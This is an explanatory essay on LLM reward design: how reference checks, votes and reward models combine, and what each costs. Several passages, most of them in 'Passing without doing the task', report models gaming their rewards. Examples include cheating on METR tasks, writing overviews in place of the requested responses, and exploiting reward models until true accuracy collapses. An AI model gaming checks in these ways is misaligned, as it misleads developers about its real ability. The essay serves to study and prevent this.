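Developers can also use the check before training the LLM, to create or correct the comparisons. They sample several answers to a prompt, run the check on each, and label every passing answer as preferred to every failing one. If two of eight answers pass, this produces twelve comparisons.

A reward model can learn from these pairs with the same loss used for votes, but training now raises the score of the correct answer.

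The pairs can also train the LLM directly, without a reward model, through direct preference optimisation, one of the standard methods that Zeng and colleagues cover. Rearranging the formula for the trained LLM gives

r(y) = (1/β) ln[π(y)/π_0(y)] + a constant.

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one score from another. The LLM's own probabilities can therefore replace the reward model's scores in the loss. With β = 1, the loss for a pair starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.22 if the passing answer becomes twice as likely and the failing one half as likely. But the loss depends only on the ratio of those changes, so training can also reduce it by making both answers less likely, provided the failing answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

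Replacing votes with a check's result is more effective than adding check-made pairs to outnumber them. If 60 of 100 voters prefer 398 to the correct answer, 408, a developer who keeps the votes must add at least 21 check-made pairs to give 408 a majority of 61 to 60, and the fitted scores would still be almost equal. If the developer discards the votes on that pair, the check alone determines the ranking. Votes between two answers that both pass the check can stay in the data.

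A reward model trained on these pairs can learn any feature that distinguishes passing answers from failing ones, not only correctness. If failing answers are usually shorter, the model can reduce its loss by scoring longer answers higher. Choosing pairs of similar length and format makes this less likely. Prompts on which every answer passes or every answer fails produce no pairs.

### Training a judge where answers can be checked

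A judge trained on preference pairs made with reference checks can also score open-ended answers, where no check exists. Developers hope it learns to recognise careful reasoning and unsupported claims in general, instead of features specific to mathematics or code.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used a version of this idea for Kimi K2 in 2025. On open-ended prompts, the model judged its own answers in pairs against written criteria, and the results determined the reward. Moonshot continually updated the judge using answers to checkable prompts, so that the checks also influenced how it judged open-ended answers. Moonshot acknowledges in its technical report that the criteria may favour confident answers even when the matter is uncertain.

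Tao and colleagues' experiments give a direct reason for caution about relying on this kind of transfer. Their reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, was trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers. On such problems, it scored a passing answer above a failing one about 79% of the time on average, though for 14% of prompts it did little better than chance. The researchers then used it as the only reward in training on different sets of problems.

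When the LLM was trained on problems with easy-to-check answers, its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose to about 80% and stayed there. When it was trained on problems with hard-to-check answers, accuracy fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and was close to zero by step 150, while the average reward climbed above 40. The second set was probably harder as well, so it may have been easier for the LLM to earn high scores from the reward model than to solve the problems. Either way, the judge's accuracy on checkable problems did not predict the collapse.

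A judge can fail even when it can see the correct answer. Ackermann and colleagues trained a very small LLM on school mathematics, and the judge was another small LLM that was given the correct answers. The trained LLM learned to get high rewards for wrong answers, and its true accuracy collapsed.

Reward models tend to become less accurate as the LLM's answers drift from the ones they were trained on. Developers can collect new comparisons during training, but that is expensive. A stronger penalty for diverging from the starting LLM limits the drift but slows learning. Ackermann and colleagues instead steer training towards solutions where small changes to the LLM barely affect its reward, on the theory that exploitable errors tend to be sharp peaks. This prevented the collapse in their experiment, but their theory doesn't rule out exploitable errors that cover a broad, flat region.

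### When every answer fails

RLVR often provides no training signal on hard problems. If all eight answers in a group fail, every reward equals the average of 0, so no answer becomes more or less likely. This happens in 66% of groups when an LLM solves a problem 5% of the time, and in 92% when it solves one 1% of the time. A gate has the same limitation, because it also gives every failing answer zero.

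Tao and colleagues designed *Hybrid Reinforcement* to fill this gap without letting preferences overrule the check. They first divide a prompt's answers into passes and fails. They then rescale the preference scores within each class so that they fit a narrow band:

R = −α + 2α(r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min) for a fail,

R = 1 − α + 2α(r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min) for a pass.

Here r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest scores within the class, and α sets the width of the bands. The paper allows a different width for each class but used equal ones. With α = 0.05, failing answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and passing answers get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. If a group contained only the correct answer with a score of 0.2 and the wrong one with a score of 1.5, their rewards would be 0.95 and −0.05, the bottom of their respective bands.

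When all the answers fail, their rewards still differ by up to 0.1, so the LLM learns from them, and what it learns depends on the reward model. Training helps if the highest-scoring failures are nearly correct, or are right answers that the check wrongly rejected, but if they are merely persuasive, the LLM learns to persuade. The narrow bands limit this harm, but dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation would remove that protection by scaling small differences up to the size of large ones.

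The method also gives more weight to prompts whose preference scores vary widely. Tao and colleagues compared it with each reward alone by training a small LLM, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 2,000 problems at a time. Each cell below shows the average accuracy on four benchmarks with easily checked answers, then the average on two whose answers are hard to check by rule.

| Training problems | Reward model alone | Check alone | Hybrid |
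|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4% / 54.6% | 58.3% / 57.1% | 62.0% / 66.3% |
| Hard to check | 55.1% / 53.7% | 47.4% / 54.2% | 56.8% / 56.5% |
| Half of each | 55.1% / 54.0% | 56.1% / 58.9% | 58.8% / 64.1% |

The hybrid had the best average in every row, and also with a second LLM, OctoThinker-8B. It didn't score highest on every benchmark. For example, after OctoThinker trained on easily checked problems, the hybrid scored 28.4% on one of the hard-to-check benchmarks, behind both the reward model (29.6%) and the check (31.6%).

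The largest gains came from training on problems that the check could handle. When the LLM trained on hard-to-check problems, the hybrid beat the reward model alone by less than three points on either set of benchmarks. Training on these problems with the check alone left the LLM slightly less accurate on easily checked benchmarks than before reinforcement learning (47.4% against 48.2%). This fits how the researchers chose the problems. They took ones where a generated answer had failed the check, so many groups probably gave no useful signal.

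The finer scores seem to matter most among failing answers. When only failing answers received graded scores, accuracy on easily checked benchmarks rose from 59.4% to 61.4%. Using a reward model ten times larger brought no clear improvement.

These experiments cover small LLMs and mathematics. The reward model was trained on correct and incorrect answers instead of human votes, so its mistakes probably differ from those of voters. The results are good evidence for keeping a judge's scores inside bands set by a check, but they don't show how well the method would work with a reward model that has learned people's taste for flattery or length.

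### What developers report using

Published accounts of recent models mostly describe routing. Moonshot's 2026 report on Kimi K2.5 describes rule-based rewards for tasks with verifiable solutions and LLM-based reward models for general tasks. DeepSeek divided the work similarly for R1 in 2025. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that using them for longer could lead the model to exploit them.

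The type of reward also affects how freely developers let an LLM change during training. Ackermann and colleagues note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for drifting from the starting LLM on tasks with rule-based rewards. They warn that if the reward comes from a reward model or an LLM judge, which can make errors, dropping the penalty risks letting the LLM being trained exploit those errors.

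In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says the factors in its rewards include correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to its own rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers. It doesn't give the weights or say whether the other signals can outweigh a failed correctness check.

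## What the correction costs

A reference check corrects a ranking or a reward only on prompts that have a reference, and only for the quality it tests. Developers who rely on checks still need votes to judge everything else people want from an answer. They also have to pay for the references and decide who writes them.

### How many requests have a checkable answer

The best public data on what people ask chatbots come from OpenAI. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an LLM to sort by topic about 1.1 million messages sent on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. Programming made up 4.2% of them, mathematical calculation 3% and data analysis 0.4%. Reference checks are most common in these three subjects, which together account for only 7.6% of messages.

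A further 24% of messages in mid-2025 asked for information, which Chatterji and colleagues describe as facts that should be the same for every user, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. Adding them brings the total to about 32%. That estimate is generous, because the category also covers recipes and products to buy, and nobody has written a machine-readable answer key for most of the facts. However, some of the 10% of messages that ask for tutoring involve exercises with definite answers. Most of the remaining messages ask for writing or for personal advice, such as a workout plan.

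These figures probably understate technical use. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a page of regularly updated usage statistics, they exclude business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The mix of requests also varies between products. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from five chatbots, technical help accounted for 17.0% of requests to Claude, and information seeking for 63.3% of those to Perplexity, a search-based chatbot. On Chatbot Arena, about 30% of prompts concern programming and AI, so reference checks would cover a larger share of prompts there than in ordinary use.

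Even programming is only partly checkable. *BigCodeArena* (2025) sorted the coding requests from 14,000 conversations into six topics, including web design, games and code written as art. Unit tests can show that a game runs and keeps score correctly, but not whether people would enjoy playing it.

Counting prompts understates what a check could do, because an answer to an open-ended request can contain checkable facts. A travel plan, for example, may include opening hours and train times. *WildClaims* (2025) estimates that 18% to 51% of conversations in a public ChatGPT dataset contain factual assertions that need verification. Methods that matched human judgements fairly well gave estimates as high as 76%. Checking those facts would catch a plan that sends someone to a closed museum, though it wouldn't show whether the plan suits them.

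Some votes on uncheckable prompts are not worth protecting. Jung and colleagues found over 1,000 Arena prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there". Users picked a winner 79% of the time, although the answers often barely differed.

### Whether the gains carry over

Low coverage would matter less if training an LLM on checkable problems also made it better at everything else. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training the same small LLM, Qwen3-4B-Base, on different prompts and rewards. Each run used 5,000 prompts and the same training algorithm. The benchmarks MATH500 and HumanEval have checkable answers, while AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often an LLM judge prefers a model's open-ended answers to a baseline's.

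| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, reference check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |
| Mathematics with a check, then chat with a reward model | 83.2% | 84.8% | 48.8% | 80.3% |

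Training with a mathematics check improved open-ended answers, producing 45% of chat training's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and 71% of its gain on Arena-Hard. More checkable data didn't close the gap. A model that other researchers trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts, from many subjects, scored about the same on both benchmarks as the one trained on mathematics.

Both chat benchmarks measure an LLM judge's preferences, so some of the reward model's advantage could come from training the model to produce answers that such a judge prefers. Style is unlikely to explain all of the advantage, because the chat-trained model still led on Arena-Hard by 77.0% to 62.8% after an adjustment for length and formatting. It also led on both benchmarks with a different judge.

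More surprisingly, gains also transferred from chat to mathematics. The LLM trained on chat prompts never received a reference answer, yet it did about as well on MATH500 as the one trained with a check. The LLM trained with a check did better only on the hardest problems, from the AIME competition, where it scored 14.3% against 11.7%. These results seem to conflict with Tao and colleagues' experiment, in which training on a reward model alone drove accuracy almost to zero. Yin and colleagues used a different reward model and only 60 rounds of training, so accuracy might still have collapsed in longer runs. Their results nevertheless weaken the claim that a small LLM needs a reference check to improve at mathematics.

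*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, 2025) also reports that reasoning learned from checkable problems transfers poorly to tasks such as outlining an essay or planning meals. Training the model to reason at length on open-ended prompts, with a reward model scoring its answers, raised results on three chat benchmarks by 3 to 7 points over standard RLHF. Long reasoning therefore seems useful outside mathematics, but the model has to be trained to use it on such tasks.

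A developer can train with both the reference check and the reward model, but the order matters. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, using the check first gave the best MATH500 score of any 4B run. In the reverse order, the mathematics stage lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2% to 52.2%.

### Readability

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek described in 2025, shows what can happen when a check supplies nearly all of the reward. DeepSeek started with a base model trained only to predict text and rewarded it for correct answers and a required format, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. Average accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. Neither fault reduced the reward, because a correct final answer passed however the reasoning was written.

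DeepSeek repaired these faults when it built R1. It began with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then added a reward for the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. The language reward slightly lowered accuracy, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result. A later stage of reinforcement learning combined rule-based rewards with preference-based ones for helpfulness and harmlessness. That stage raised R1's scores by about 25 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 17 on Arena-Hard, and changed its AIME score by less than 2 points.

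The language reward is a deterministic rule, so the failure occurred partly because nobody had written a check for an easily measured quality. Clarity is harder to reduce to a rule. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems could make its solutions harder to follow. They then also trained it to write solutions that a much smaller model could verify, which helped people with little time judge the solutions more accurately. However, the model was less accurate than it would have been if trained for correctness alone.

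### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. A reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else gives a model no reason to admit doubt. If its best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Adam Kalai and colleagues made this argument in 2025 about both benchmarks and training.

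One remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when p, the probability of being correct, is greater than t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model that is 60% sure does better to abstain.

Another remedy is to ask for a stated confidence q and reward it together with the check's verdict c:

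R = c − (q − c)².

The expected reward is p² − (q − p)², which is highest when q equals p. A model that is right 60% of the time receives 0.36 on average if it reports 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it reports 100%. Greater accuracy also raises the reward, because p² rises with p. In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues trained models with this reward and found that it improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy, whereas ordinary pass/fail training harmed calibration.

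Overconfidence therefore comes from the usual scoring rule, which developers can change while keeping the answer key. Preference training has a similar problem. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated before post-training, which included RLHF, and much less so afterwards.

### Variety

A pass/fail reward also gives a model no extra reward for finding a second correct method. In the exact solution to the training problem, two correct answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions. But real training uses small samples, so a method that happens to appear more often early on gets reinforced more often, and rarer methods can disappear.

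Researchers look for this effect with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time, while a trained model solves 60 of them 90% of the time and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves an average of 54% of the problems and the base model solves 5%. With 64 attempts, the trained model solves 60% and the base model solves 96%.

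In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues reported that models trained with verifiable rewards beat their base models when given few attempts but fell behind them when given many. Yin and colleagues found no such reversal on 90 AIME problems. Their trained models beat the base model at every number of attempts up to 32, though a reversal might appear with more. Falling behind the base model in this way matters most to someone who wants many different attempts, such as a mathematician with a proof checker, and much less to someone who reads only one answer.

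Votes don't reliably preserve variety either. Robert Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF made models' outputs substantially less varied than supervised training did. Developers who want varied answers probably have to reward variety directly, whichever signal they use for quality.

### Passing without doing the task

A model can also learn to produce answers that pass the check but are not what its designers wanted. Because optimisation can find these false passes, a false-pass rate measured on ordinary answers can greatly understate the risk.

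Whether cheating counts as failure or success can greatly change a measurement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same tasks, at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

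The gap is so large partly because a time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. If a model's success rate falls by only 5 percentage points each time tasks double in length, counting cheating as success on an extra 15% of tasks lengthens the time horizon by three doublings, or a factor of eight.

Learned reward models have the same weakness, and Ackermann and colleagues treat both kinds of reward as imperfect stand-ins for what developers want. The two kinds differ in how easily training leads a model to exploit a fault. A reward model may score slightly more flattery slightly higher, so training can approach the fault in small steps. A pass/fail check gives no reward until a trick works completely, and then it gives full reward. If one of eight answers passes by a trick and the others fail honestly, subtracting the average reward leaves the trick with +0.875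 and each honest failure with −0.125. Hard tasks are the most exposed because few honest answers pass.

Checks are easier to repair than reward models, because a developer can find and correct the faulty rule. A reward model has no list of rules to inspect, so correcting it usually means retraining it. But a program can pass an answer that avoids the task, which a person reading the answer may notice at once. People should therefore read a sample of passing answers, and developers should keep some tests out of training.

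Breaking a task into many small requirements doesn't remove the problem. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes checklists for 130,000 user instructions, with each item as objective as possible. In early experiments, models trained to satisfy the checklists sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training with program-computed rewards, mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. That is one person's experience on a small budget, but it shows that a rising reward is weak evidence of progress even when a program calculates it.

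### Who writes the key

Whoever writes the reference decides which answer counts as right. Few people would object to this when the question is 17 × 24, but a reference answer on whether a war was justified would impose one side's view on every model ranked or trained with it.

The decision starts with the choice of questions, before anyone writes an answer. Jung and colleagues note that a small group of people designs most evaluations, while a much larger and more varied public relies on the results. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) illustrate what such a group can miss. They collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. When they sorted the conversations without preset categories, they found that religious questions were a distinct use in Nigeria and Pakistan. OpenAI's categories put such questions under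 "Practical Guidance", along with questions about symptoms. An answer key for the religious questions would often have to favour one tradition over another.

Excluding subjective claims helps, but it doesn't settle which claims count as subjective. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) asks an LLM to decide whether a claim is verifiable. The claim must be specific, unambiguous and not purely subjective, though it can include a subjective term that implies a measurable tendency. "Rent control is unfair" would probably fail this test, while "rent control reduces new building" would probably pass. Economists could still disagree about the second claim, because a claim can be verifiable in principle before anyone has settled it.

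The case for overruling a vote depends on what the voter was trying to do. Someone who picks 398 as the answer to 17 × 24 presumably wants the right product and would change their vote if shown the multiplication, so the check serves their aim. Overruling a vote for the plainer of two poems would replace the reader's aim with that of whoever wrote the answer key. On this argument, a reference check may overrule votes only when the question has a right answer and the voters got it wrong, and voters should settle reasonable disagreements.

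Some people may prefer an answer they know is false, perhaps because it is funny or comforting. A leaderboard can report their votes as real preferences, but those votes aren't evidence that the answer is correct, so they shouldn't raise a model's accuracy score.

A stronger objection is that leaving disputed questions to votes isn't neutral either, because the majority of whoever happens to use the website then decides them. This is a good reason not to treat a vote as the truth, but it doesn't give the writer of an answer key any better claim to settle the question. An evaluator could instead check the facts that all sides accept and keep separate rankings for different groups of users on the rest.

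Telling an error from a disagreement is the hard part in practice. It would be reasonable to have several people write the reference independently, publish it with its sources and let users challenge it. If informed people still disagree after seeing the evidence, the question shouldn't have a single answer key. Even experts can disagree about technical references, as OpenAI's reviewers did over which SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken.

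### The expense of references

Checking arithmetic takes almost no work once the answer key exists, but checking factual prose takes a lot. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a typical process. An LLM first lists every verifiable claim in an answer. Another LLM call then uses web search to check the claims in batches of ten, and the process keeps a verdict only if two separate runs agree. Because an LLM gives the verdict, this isn't a reference check in the strict sense.

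*WildClaims* extracted 121,905 claims from 7,587 messages, or about 16 per message. At that rate, eight answers to each of 5,000 prompts would contain about 640,000 claims. Checking each claim twice in batches of ten would take about 128,000 searches by an LLM, and training would need more searches whenever the model wrote new answers.

Requiring two runs to agree removes some random errors. If each run is wrong on 10% of claims, independently of the other, they disagree on 18%, and about 1.2% of the verdicts they agree on are wrong. But if both runs rely on the same misleading web page, they will agree on the same mistake, just as voters do.

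A less demanding option is to reward similarity to a written reference. *BLEUBERI* (2025) trains models to follow instructions using BLEU, a deterministic score that counts the runs of words an answer shares with a reference. This lets a fixed program score answers to many open-ended prompts, but it measures wording instead of truth. If a 20-word answer copies the reference except for writing 398 instead of 408 in the middle, standard BLEU still gives it about 0.86 out of 1. A correct answer in different words could score much lower.

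References also need maintenance. The answer key for "Who holds the world record?" goes out of date when someone breaks the record, and the check then rejects answers that name the new holder. Faulty keys, like those in FrontierMath, add to the work.

An answer key can be reused, while each new comparison needs another vote. If a key costs $20 to write and a vote costs 50 cents, the key becomes cheaper after 40 comparisons. This favours checks for stable questions that evaluators will use many times. For a question that one person asks once, it is usually better to ask that person which answer they prefer.

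### Which signal should lead

When a check and the votes conflict, the leading signal in the table should prevail. If a request combines several types of task, each part follows its own row.

| Type of task | Leading signal | Why | Use for the other signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed answer, such as a calculation | Reference check | A vote for a wrong answer is an error, and a key is cheap to reuse. | Votes choose the clearer of two correct answers. |
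| Code | Tests for behaviour; votes for appearance and enjoyment | A program has to work, but tests can't judge a website's design or a game's appeal. | People read a sample of passing programs to catch tricks and weak tests. |
| Factual prose | Checks on individual claims, where good sources exist | Voters often overlook false statements, especially confident ones. | Votes judge clarity, emphasis and usefulness. |
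| Advice | Informed preference, after checks on safety and facts | The best advice depends on the person's aims and circumstances, but no one benefits from a false premise. | Checks reject answers with dangerous errors or false claims. |
| Taste, such as poems or jokes | Votes, with separate rankings where groups differ | The reader's preference is what the evaluator wants to measure. | Checks enforce only what the user asked for, such as fourteen lines. |
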